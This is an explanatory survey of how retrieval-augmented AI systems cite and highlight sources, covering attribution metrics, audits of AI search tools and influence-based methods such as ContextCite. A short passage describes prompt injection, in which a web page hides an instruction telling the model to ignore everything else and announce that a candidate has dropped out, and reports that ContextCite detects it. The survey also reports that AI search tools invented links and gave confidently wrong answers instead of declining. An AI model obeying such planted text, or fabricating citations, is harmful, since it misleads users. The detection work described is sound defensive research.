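# Passage highlighting and source identification in retrieval-augmented AI systems

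## How retrieval-augmented systems answer, and what a highlight can mark

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question. It then gives this material to the model, which writes the answer. Organisations use RAG when the answer is in private or recent documents that the model was not trained on.

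Many of these systems also show where an answer came from. A citation is a marker in the answer that points to a document or to a passage in it. A citation that gives only the document's name identifies the document but leaves the reader to find the passage. A highlight marks the exact words in the source that the system connects with a statement in the answer.

A standard RAG system can answer without showing its sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers on generating text with evidence, points out that such a system needs an extra mechanism to refer readers to its documents. Builders have added quite different mechanisms, so two highlights that look identical may mark text for different reasons. A reader who wants to rely on them has to know which reason applies.

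### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant: "How much paid parental leave can I take?" Among the documents on the company's system are three (all invented) that deal with the matter:

- The current staff handbook, in force since January 2026: "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave. They qualify after twelve months of service."
- The 2022 handbook, which the current one replaced: "New parents may take 16 weeks of paid leave. They qualify after twelve months of service."
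- A news article from December 2025: "From January the company will give new parents 20 weeks of paid leave, up from 16."

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages that run from a sentence to a few hundred words. By default, OpenAI's retrieval service cuts files into passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each passage shares 400 tokens with the next. The overlap keeps a sentence near a cut together with its neighbours. It also puts almost every sentence of a long document into two passages, which makes it harder to say where a sentence came from.

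The system then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. OpenAI gives the example "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% for similarity of meaning, even though it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words but scores only 28%. OpenAI's service returns up to ten passages unless the developer asks for more, and the developer can also set a minimum score or give some weight to matching keywords. Google describes a similar sequence for its File Search tool.

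In the parental leave case, the two handbooks use almost the same words, so they get almost the same score. Ranking them by similarity of meaning doesn't show which one is in force. A developer can restrict the search to files from a date range, but only if somebody has attached a date to each file.

The system then adds the highest-ranked passages to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes. OpenAI's sample code wraps each passage in tags with the file's name and identifier, adds the employee's question, and instructs the model to answer concisely from the sources. The model writes: "You can take 20 weeks of paid parental leave. You qualify after twelve months of service." The interface displays this answer with some indication of sources beside it.

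A model instructed to answer from the sources may still use in-weight knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without a retrieved passage. A fluent sentence about parental leave could come from that knowledge.

### Keeping track of the place

To highlight the right words, the interface needs the document's identifier and the position of the words in the document. Every processing step has to preserve both. If a passage begins at character 48,000 of the handbook, and the sentence about 20 weeks begins at character 310 of the passage, the highlight must begin at character 48,310 of the handbook. If the splitting step didn't keep the passage's starting position, the interface can only search the handbook for the sentence, and may highlight the wrong place if the sentence occurs more than once.

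Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives a simple example with a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the colour of the grass gives the document's number and the character range, 0 to 20. Instead of retyping the quotation, the model produces a citation in a standard format, and software turns that into the cited text and its location, so the quoted words ought to be the document's own.

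Other products return less. OpenAI's file search tool attaches a file name, a file identifier and a number called an "index" to the answer. The index marks where the citation belongs in the answer, as an OpenAI engineer confirmed in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, a thread on the company's forum, though a developer could easily mistake it for a position in the source. By default, the tool's response identifies the source document but omits the retrieved passages, so highlighting a passage takes further work.

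Some systems have the model write out the supporting words and then search for them in the source. An exact search often fails because models alter quotations slightly. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) then tries a fuzzy search, which accepts near matches. If that also fails, it prompts the model again, up to five times, and then uses the coarser attribution the system already had, or all the source documents together. A very broad highlight in such a system may mean only that the matching failed.

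PDFs make the problem worse, because a PDF stores fragments of text with their places on the page and has no clean running text underneath. Words break across lines, superscripts float free, and one dash may have several encodings. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*, handle this in three steps. They first convert the quotation and the page to a common form (one kind of dash, one encoding for each symbol) and record, for every character, which fragment it came from and where in the fragment it stood. They then search for the quotation. If no exact match turns up and the quotation has at least five tokens, they compare it with stretches of the page of roughly its own length, and score each stretch by

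score = (tokens that both share in the same order) / (length of the longer of the two).

The best stretch counts as a match if it scores at least 0.8. Finally, they trace the matched characters back to their fragments and draw rectangles on the page.

On 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers, this method located 92.6%, compared with 43.6% for an ordinary text search and 19.1% for a lookup in an index of boxes prepared in advance. The character-level record also makes the edges of the highlight more precise. Colouring every fragment that the match touched would have added an average of 62.8 characters per quotation, enough to include the start of an unquoted sentence. Six evaluators from the researchers' own laboratory judged 91.9% of the results exactly right and found no usable highlight for 7.9%. In the remaining 0.2% or so, the method marked the wrong words, so when it failed,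 the reader nearly always saw no highlight, which a PDF's typography can cause.

Commercial services are less precise with PDFs. Anthropic returns only page numbers and cannot cite a scan that contains no extractable text. Google added page-level citations to File Search in May 2026 (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026, *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*). A model that reads images of pages instead of extracted text can cite a region of the image. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model to return a page number and the corners of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The box must enclose a complete element, such as a paragraph or a table.

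### How much to mark

A system can point to a document, a passage, a sentence or a phrase. The table shows what each choice leaves the employee to do for the statement "You qualify after twelve months of service". The percentages come from the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, in which the categories "paragraph" and "token" correspond roughly to passage and phrase. A few papers cite tables, images or other material instead.

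| Level | What the employee sees | Share of surveyed papers | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | "Staff handbook, 2026" | 43% | Search the handbook for the rule |
| Passage | The part of the handbook on leave | 40% | Read several rules to find one |
| Sentence | "They qualify after twelve months of service." | 12% | Look back to learn who "they" are |
| Phrase | "twelve months" | 2% | Work out twelve months of what, and for whom |

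A long highlight takes more time to read, but the length of the statement it supports matters just as much. Hirsch and colleagues observe that one sentence of an answer often contains several facts from several documents, so a reader who doubts one fact has to go through all the sources for the sentence. They propose letting the reader select the doubtful words and get evidence for those alone. Their software first rewrites the selection as a sentence that can stand by itself, replacing "they" with "consumers" in one example, because the search might otherwise return evidence about the wrong people.

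Finer marks are harder for the models to get right. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same long documents, divided into units of 1 to 32 sentences, and had them answer questions with citations to the units. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, so that larger units would not score higher just by containing more. Citations were worst with units of one or two sentences and usually best with four to eight, about a paragraph. Going from the finest units to the best size raised the citation score by between 2 and 97%, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. The researchers think the smallest units do worse because a single sentence often depends on the one before it, as "They qualify after twelve months" does.

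The score came from another model acting as judge, which agreed exactly with human annotators 81% of the time. It measures whether a model picks adequate evidence, and the study did not time readers. A paragraph could therefore be the best unit for a model to cite but still be slow for a person to check. An interface can cite the paragraph and mark the decisive sentence inside it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) sets the sensible target of marking the shortest spans that together support everything in the answer sentence they are attached to. For the twelve-month rule, both sentences of the handbook passage need marking, because the first identifies "they".

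### Four facts that one mark may report

Suppose the assistant highlights "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave" in the current handbook. The employee might take the highlight to mean that the search retrieved this passage, that the passage supports the answer, that it influenced the answer, or that the answer is true. These are four separate claims, and some can easily be true while others are false.

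Retrieval is the weakest of them. All three passages came back from the search, including the one from 2022.

A passage supports a statement if the passage, read on its own, gives good reason to accept the statement. Both the current handbook and the news article support "20 weeks". The 2022 handbook supports the rule about twelve months but not "20 weeks".

A passage influenced a statement if it made the model more likely to write that statement. The employee cannot find this out by reading. The model may have taken the figure of 20 from the news article, and the software may then have marked the handbook because its wording was a closer match.

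Whether an answer is true depends on the company's actual policy. If the assistant had answered "16 weeks" and highlighted the 2022 handbook, the answer would have been wrong even though the search had retrieved the highlighted passage, which fully supported the answer and very probably influenced it.

Some highlights show only that two texts share words. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers for researchers to correct. It compares each extracted value with the paper by fuzzy matching and displays how strong the match is. On request, it also searches the paper for the three paragraphs that best fit the value and puts the shared words in bold. The search runs after the model has produced the value, so the bold type is no evidence that a paragraph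 influenced the model. It is also weak evidence that the paragraph supports the value, because a paragraph denying that leave lasts 20 weeks would share the same words as a claim that it does. The search is still a good way to find the relevant passage for a researcher who intends to read it anyway.

Vendors differ on whether they describe citations in terms of support or influence. Anthropic describes its citations as the passages that support each claim, while Google describes its own as the parts of the documents that the model used to generate the answer. A customer could easily think both companies are promising the same thing.

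### Corroborative and contributive attribution

The usual names for this distinction come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that influenced it. The paper's definitions start from a source *s* and a pair *z*, which consists of the question and a stretch of the answer.

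A corroborative evaluator is a function *v*(*z*, *s*) that equals 1 if *s* corroborates *z* and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" may mean that *s* contains the same words as *z*, that *z* paraphrases *s*, or that *z* follows logically from *s*. The definition doesn't depend on which model wrote *z*, so the same passages would corroborate the sentence about 20 weeks if a different model had written it.

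A contributive evaluator depends on the model, *M*. It scores how important the source *s* was to *M*, from 0 to 1, by comparison with a model that never had *s*. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained on everything except *s*. In an appendix, they extend the definition to the context, which is the version that matters for RAG. There, the comparison is with what the model would have written without the passage. One variant counts a source only if its absence changes what the answer means. In their example, the model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source would count if, without it, the model answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the model merely switched to 3,475,000 metres.

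Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a case in which a search for support and a search for influence give different results. When a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for support may find no passage, because nothing in the context backs the statement, but a search for influence should find the passage that the model misread. In the parental leave case, the model might misread "up from 16" in the news article and answer "16 weeks", so the article would have caused an error that it contradicts. If the model had instead answered from in-weight knowledge, a search for influence should find no passage, even if the context contained a supporting one.

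Researchers and builders hold three views of what a highlight should show. The first is that it should show text that supports the answer, however the model produced it, so a highlight is correct if it passes tests of support. The second is that it should show the text that caused the model to write the answer. Researchers estimate this by ablation, which means removing passages and measuring how the answer's probability changes. The third is that the system should choose passages before it writes and then assemble the answer from them, so that the highlight shows which passages it chose. *Attribute First, then Generate* uses this approach.

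The three views could lead to different highlights for the employee's question. Under the support view, the system could mark either the current handbook or the news article. If the model took its figure from the article, the causal view would require marking the article, even if the employee would rather see the handbook. A system built for assembly would have had to choose between the two sources before writing the answer.

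## The view that a highlight should show text that supports the answer

The employee who asked about parental leave wants to know whether she can count on 20 weeks. If the assistant highlights "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave" in the current handbook, she can find out by reading that sentence and checking the document's date. She doesn't need access to the model or any knowledge of how it works. A colleague who reads the same sentence should reach the same conclusion, and so should an auditor two years later, even if the company has replaced the model by then.

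People already hold each other to this standard. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) borrow the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where an editor's sources must fully support each statement. An editor who has known a fact for years can meet this requirement by looking up a source afterwards.

The support view also works when the model draws on knowledge stored in its weights. Even if the model would have written the same sentence without any documents, a supporting passage lets the employee check it. A passage that caused the answer but doesn't support it gives her no reason to believe the answer, though it would interest the engineer who has to find out what went wrong. The drawback is that a highlight can pass every test of support even if the model wrote the statement first and found a passage for it later, which researchers call post-rationalization.

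### The "according to" test

To measure support, researchers need a definition that different judges will apply in the same way. The standard one comes from a Google team, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement *s* "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if it meets two conditions:

1. Along with *s*, the system provides *P*, one or more parts of some collection of sources, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia.
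2. An ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

In the paper's main example, *P* is a paragraph giving George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a hearer can work it out from the dates. The definition therefore allows some reasoning, and judges may disagree about how much. One of the paper's hard cases gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures are for the cinema versions.

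A sentence also needs a definite meaning before anyone can test whether a source supports it. "He was 25 years old" has none until the judge knows who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have the judge work out the full meaning from the conversation so far and test that meaning against the source. They also fix a time for each statement, because "Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true on some dates and false on others. Their annotators first decide whether they can understand a sentence, and only then whether the source supports it.

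The definition excludes truth and source quality by design, so the outdated answer of 16 weeks passes if it cites the 2022 handbook. Rashkin and colleagues want separate measures for source quality and assume that a system will choose trustworthy sources. A defender of the support view can add that "according to" keeps the reader aware of the source. If she sees "2022" beside the passage, she has the information she needs to reject the answer, but this defence only works if the interface shows the date and she notices it.

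### Two ways to attach a citation

The most common method is to have the model cite as it writes. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The system retrieves five 100-word passages, numbers them and puts them in the context, along with an instruction to cite them and two sample answers that include citations. The model then writes a sentence followed by one or more passage numbers, which software turns into links. The model predicts passage numbers the same way it predicts words, so it can attach the wrong number to a good sentence.

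Alternatively, the system can match sources to the answer after the model has finished writing it. A second program splits the answer into sentences, compares each one with the candidate passages and attaches the best match. The crudest comparison counts shared words. "You can take 20 weeks of paid parental leave" shares six words with the current handbook's sentence on the length of leave and five with the 2022 handbook's, so this method picks the right source by a margin of only one word.

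Comparing embeddings also finds paraphrases. Gao and colleagues tested a program that compares each sentence with the 100 best search results and cites the nearest one. Because one result is always nearest, the program cites a passage even if none of the 100 supports the sentence.

An entailment model is stricter. It learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second. It processes the passage and the sentence together, and it should reject the 2022 handbook, because a right to 16 weeks doesn't imply a right to 20. But it has to process every pair afresh, whereas a system can compute passage embeddings once and store them. A builder with many documents might therefore use embeddings to make a shortlist and the entailment model to choose from it.

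### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues also built ALCE, a collection of questions with automatic scoring for answers that contain citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts ALCE's two citation scores to answers that draw on more than text. Both scores rely on an entailment model, whose output φ(*p*, *s*) is 1 if it classifies the text *p* as implying the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise.

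Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence *s* with a set of citations *C* scores 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

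φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant.

Suppose the assistant gives the employee a longer answer and has five passages to cite (the last four are new inventions):

1. "New parents may take 20 weeks of paid leave. They qualify after twelve months of service."
2. "Employees apply for parental leave to the personnel officer of their own office."
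3. "Personnel officer, Leeds office: Maria Okafor."
4. "Sick pay starts on the first day of absence."
5. "Employees may split their annual holiday into blocks."

| Sentence in the answer | Passages cited | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parents get 20 weeks of paid leave. | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Leeds employees apply for parental leave to Maria Okafor. | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
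| New parents qualify after twelve months of service. | 1, 4 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| New parents can split their parental leave into blocks. | 5 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Passages 2 and 3 support the second sentence only when combined, so both citations count. Passage 1 is enough to support the third sentence and passage 4 adds nothing, so the citation to passage 4 doesn't count. Passage 5 is about holidays, so it doesn't support the fourth sentence, and that citation doesn't count either. Recall is 3/4 and precision is 4/6.

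Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.71.

### What the scores show about the two methods

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the March 2023 ChatGPT model reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision when it cited passages as it wrote. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which need longer explanations, recall was 51.1% and precision was 50.0%. Gao and colleagues also had the model answer without any passages and then added citations by matching embeddings. With this method, recall and precision were both 26.7% on the factual questions and 15.5% on the Reddit questions.

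Citing afterwards did much worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when citations are added, because the second set of answers came from a model that had seen no documents. Gao and colleagues found that these answers were often correct but resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the matching program had little to match.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a fairer test. Two large models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a much smaller model, trained for the job, add new ones. For Llama 3.1's answers, the smaller model left more sentences without adequate support (recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%), but a larger share of its citations were sound (precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%). F1 barely changed, going from 59.7% to 59.8%. For the other model's answers, F1 fell from 62.3% to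 61.0%. Adding citations afterwards seems to reduce support only slightly if the answering model has the passages when it writes.

A system can also get good citation scores by copying. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result, citation recall and precision were both 98.7%. But the copied text contained 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE therefore also measures correctness and fluency, since a citation score alone can be misleading.

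When a system uses a score to choose its own output, that score can overstate the improvement. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic score for citation recall. On a sample of the factual questions that people also judged, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the score from human judges rose by only 4.6. On the Reddit questions the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

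### Where entailment scores go wrong

People who judged the same citations agreed with ALCE on 85.1% of verdicts for recall and 77.6% for precision. ALCE was less reliable when it labeled citations "irrelevant", as people confirmed only 66.1% of those labels.

Gao and colleagues trace much of this to partial support, which a yes-or-no entailment model can't detect. Suppose the handbook had its two rules on separate pages, and the assistant wrote "New parents get 20 weeks of paid leave after twelve months of service", citing both pages and the news article. The first page and the article both say 20 weeks. Removing either one leaves two citations that together still support the sentence, so ALCE labels both the page and the article irrelevant. Precision is 1/3, although every citation is accurate and a careful human writer might well have included all three.

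Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by having people grade whether each citation gives the sentence full, partial or no support. A citation that gives partial support counts if all the citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. Under that rule, the three citations score 3/3.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that an entailment score takes account of only the sentence and the passages it cites. In one of their examples, a model explains inertia and cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so recall is perfect, even though a better source was available. The opposite error occurs when a passage supports part of a statement and the search found nothing better. The citation gets the lowest precision score, although it would help a reader more than no citation.

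Some sentences don't need a source. A model may begin by restating the question, or it may work out from earlier sentences that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. ALCE gives an uncited sentence a recall of 0 whatever the reason. In the answers that Xu and colleagues collected, annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to knowledge stored in the model's weights and 0.6% to the user's question. A system that sensibly left the last three groups uncited could reach a recall of at most about 87%.

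To get a better standard for judging citations, Xu and colleagues had three annotators review each of 1,200 answers from four models. For every statement that drew on the retrieved passages, the annotators saw all ten passages, not just the cited ones. They deleted bad citations, added missing ones and then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating to 62.0% of the statements and the bottom rating to 10.3%. They made edits more often because evidence was missing (11.3%) than because a citation was misleading (6.9%), and in 6.7% of cases an annotator added a more credible source.

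The correlation between ALCE-style recall and these ratings was 0.409, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues' automatic score, which is based on the question, the whole answer and all the passages, reached 0.731. Part of the improvement came from a stronger judge, since an existing recall score reached 0.607 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judge. The annotators also followed guidelines that Xu and colleagues had written around the same principles as their score, which must have raised its correlation somewhat.

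Two of the proposed changes make the score measure more than support. Rewarding credible sources brings back the judgment about quality that Rashkin and colleagues deliberately set aside. The employee would probably welcome this change, since it favours the handbook over the news article. The other change is more doubtful, because it exempts statements that rest only on in-weight knowledge. Xu and colleagues exempt them because the model had no passage to cite. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader isn't obvious to another. The exemption is fair if the aim is to grade the model's choice of citations, but it leaves the reader with uncited facts that she can't check.

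### Audits of deployed systems

Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions, and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence against the cited web pages. On a subset that three people judged, pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time.

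| System (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. YouChat, which cited very little, lowers the first figure considerably; the other three systems average 65%. The share of fully supported sentences also depended on the question, with 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essays.

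Annotators found the system with the best precision least useful and the one with the worst precision most useful. Four systems are far too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues found a plausible reason in the answers. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution and cited them accurately, so its answer was poor despite excellent support, as with ALCE's copied answers.

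These figures are out of date, since the models behind all such products have changed several times. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review, a test of eight newer tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

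The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't identify the article, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited syndicated or copied versions of an article. A licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee a correct citation.

This test measured how well tools identify documents, though people often quote it as evidence about citations in general. An invented link neither identifies a document nor supports a statement. A tool that linked to a syndicated copy failed to name the original publisher, but the copy would support a statement just as well as the original.

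### Google's links and how well they hold up

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reach more people than any of these tools. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains how the company chooses links for them. Schwartz (2026) reproduces much of that document in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google first checks that the ranked results for the query are relevant and gives snippets of them to the model. The model may also run related searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model writes its response from the results and then links to pages that support it. Google also considers page ranking, screen layout and the variety of sources when deciding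 which supporting links to display and how to display them.

This is the support view. Google uses the word "corroboration" for the step that adds the links, although it describes its File Search citations in terms of influence. Google's earlier description, *AI features and your website*, adds that its models find further supporting pages while generating the response. A link in an AI Overview may therefore lead to a page that did not influence the text. The absence of a link isn't informative either, since Google may have dropped a supporting page at the display step to save space or avoid too many similar sources.

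In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how well the linked pages support the text of the overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google and got 7,583 overviews, with a median of eight links each. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited.

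| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

In the overviews, 11.0% of claims lacked support. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews, and fewer than half did in 2.7%.

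The researchers checked the judge against two human annotators on 100 verdicts, drawn equally from the five categories. It matched them on 98 and overrated the support in the other two. Missing pages are a larger source of uncertainty. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, and more than half of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the measured share, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them.

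Citations have probably improved since 2023, but the gap between that year's 51.5% and this 89% doesn't show by how much, because the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues required the citations attached to a sentence to support all of it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery counted a fact as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it. If each fact had an independent 89% chance of support, a sentence with three facts would be fully supported only about 70% of the time, even under this looser rule.

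The looser rule matters even more for highlights. Some of Google's links contain a text fragment, a piece of the page's wording inside the web address that makes the browser scroll to those words and mark them. The judge received these fragments along with the full text of all the cited pages. A claim could therefore pass because of a paragraph that no link marked, or a page linked to a different sentence. It is still unknown how often the most widely used system of this kind marks words that themselves support the sentence beside the link.

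Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery refer to a less favourable 2025 evaluation of current systems, in which the sources cited by several models with web access did not fully support between 50% and 90% of statements. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a study by the company Oumi that measured whether AI Overviews were accurate, not whether the cited sources supported them. The study found them accurate on 85% of 4,326 searches in October 2025 and on 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model.

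Google has also changed the product since March and April, the period the 11% figure describes. It announced five updates to its links in May 2026. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google moved links inside the text higher up in October. In November, Google announced a Gemini 4 update to Search.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found in the spring that, on average, 29.8% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. They infer that Google selects sources for overviews by a separate mechanism, though query fan-out could explain much of the difference, since the extra searches return pages that the user's own query wouldn't. The cited sites were more credible, on average, than those on the first page of results, but the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no correlation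 (about 0.045) with the share of its claims that they supported. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore hardly better evidence of support for the sentence beside it than a link to an obscure site, and the reader still has to open the page and find the supporting text.

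## The view that a highlight should show the text that caused the answer

One argument for highlighting the text that influenced an answer is that it helps readers identify errors, such as a misreading of "up from 16" in the news article. If the assistant answers "16 weeks" and highlights the sentence it misread, the employee can see that the right figure is 20. Without a highlight, she learns only that something may be wrong.

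Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for cases like this. They point out that claims about influence are easy to test in principle. If a passage led the model to write a statement, removing the passage should make the model much less likely to write it.

They also use influence as a first step towards checking support. If the passages that led to a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. To test this, they took 1,000 questions from each of two collections, had the model Llama-3-8B answer them, and then asked the same model whether its answers were correct. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when given only the most influential sources than when given the whole context. Part of the gain may come from the shorter input, since the whole context was the only comparison.

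Searching for the text that influenced an answer can also expose tampering. An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page that tells the model to ignore everything else and announce that a candidate has dropped out. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of program-optimised attacks, with about 20 attacks in each set.

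### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest way to measure influence is leave-one-out scoring, which removes a single passage and checks how much less likely the answer becomes. The model doesn't write a new answer. Software feeds it the original answer and records the probability it gives to each token in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer *R*, a question *Q* and a context *C*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a passage *s* as

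score(*s*) = log p(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log p(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*)

Keeping the answer fixed avoids having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But the score then depends on the exact wording, so a passage that influenced only the wording also gets some credit.

The method runs the model once with the full context and once more for each passage. Scoring every sentence in a 98-sentence context therefore takes 99 runs.

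Leave-one-out has a more serious problem with passages that repeat each other. The current handbook and the news article both say that new parents get 20 weeks. Suppose the model writes "20 weeks" with probability 0.95 if it has either of them, and 0.05 if it has neither. Removing just one leaves the probability at 0.95, because the other is still there. Both therefore get a score of 0, although together they raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

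Search engines are built to return passages on the same subject, so this situation is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a collection in which each question comes with 15 candidate sources. For 102 of its 196 questions, at least two candidates supported the same fact.

### ContextCite: random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite removes many passages at once, in random combinations, and works out afterwards how much each one mattered:

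1. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes a number of altered contexts, dropping each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. For each altered context, it computes the probability *p* of the original answer and converts it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present: *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing.
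5. It uses each weight *w*ᵢ as the score of sentence *i*.

The fit uses LASSO, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly 0, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed, which in theory grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered contexts were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for the answer.

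ContextCite scores a single statement using only the probability of that statement's tokens, given the context and the answer up to that point. It reuses the same runs for every statement in the answer, so scoring each one after the first takes very little extra computation.

With two matching passages there are only four possible contexts, and a fit without the penalty is easy to work out by hand:

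| Passages in the context | Probability of "20 weeks" | Log-odds | Log-odds predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| Handbook only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| News article only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.42 |

The average log-odds are 2.94 in the two contexts with the handbook and 0 in the two without it. The handbook's weight is the difference, 2.94, and the article's is the same. Unlike leave-one-out, the fit gives both passages credit.

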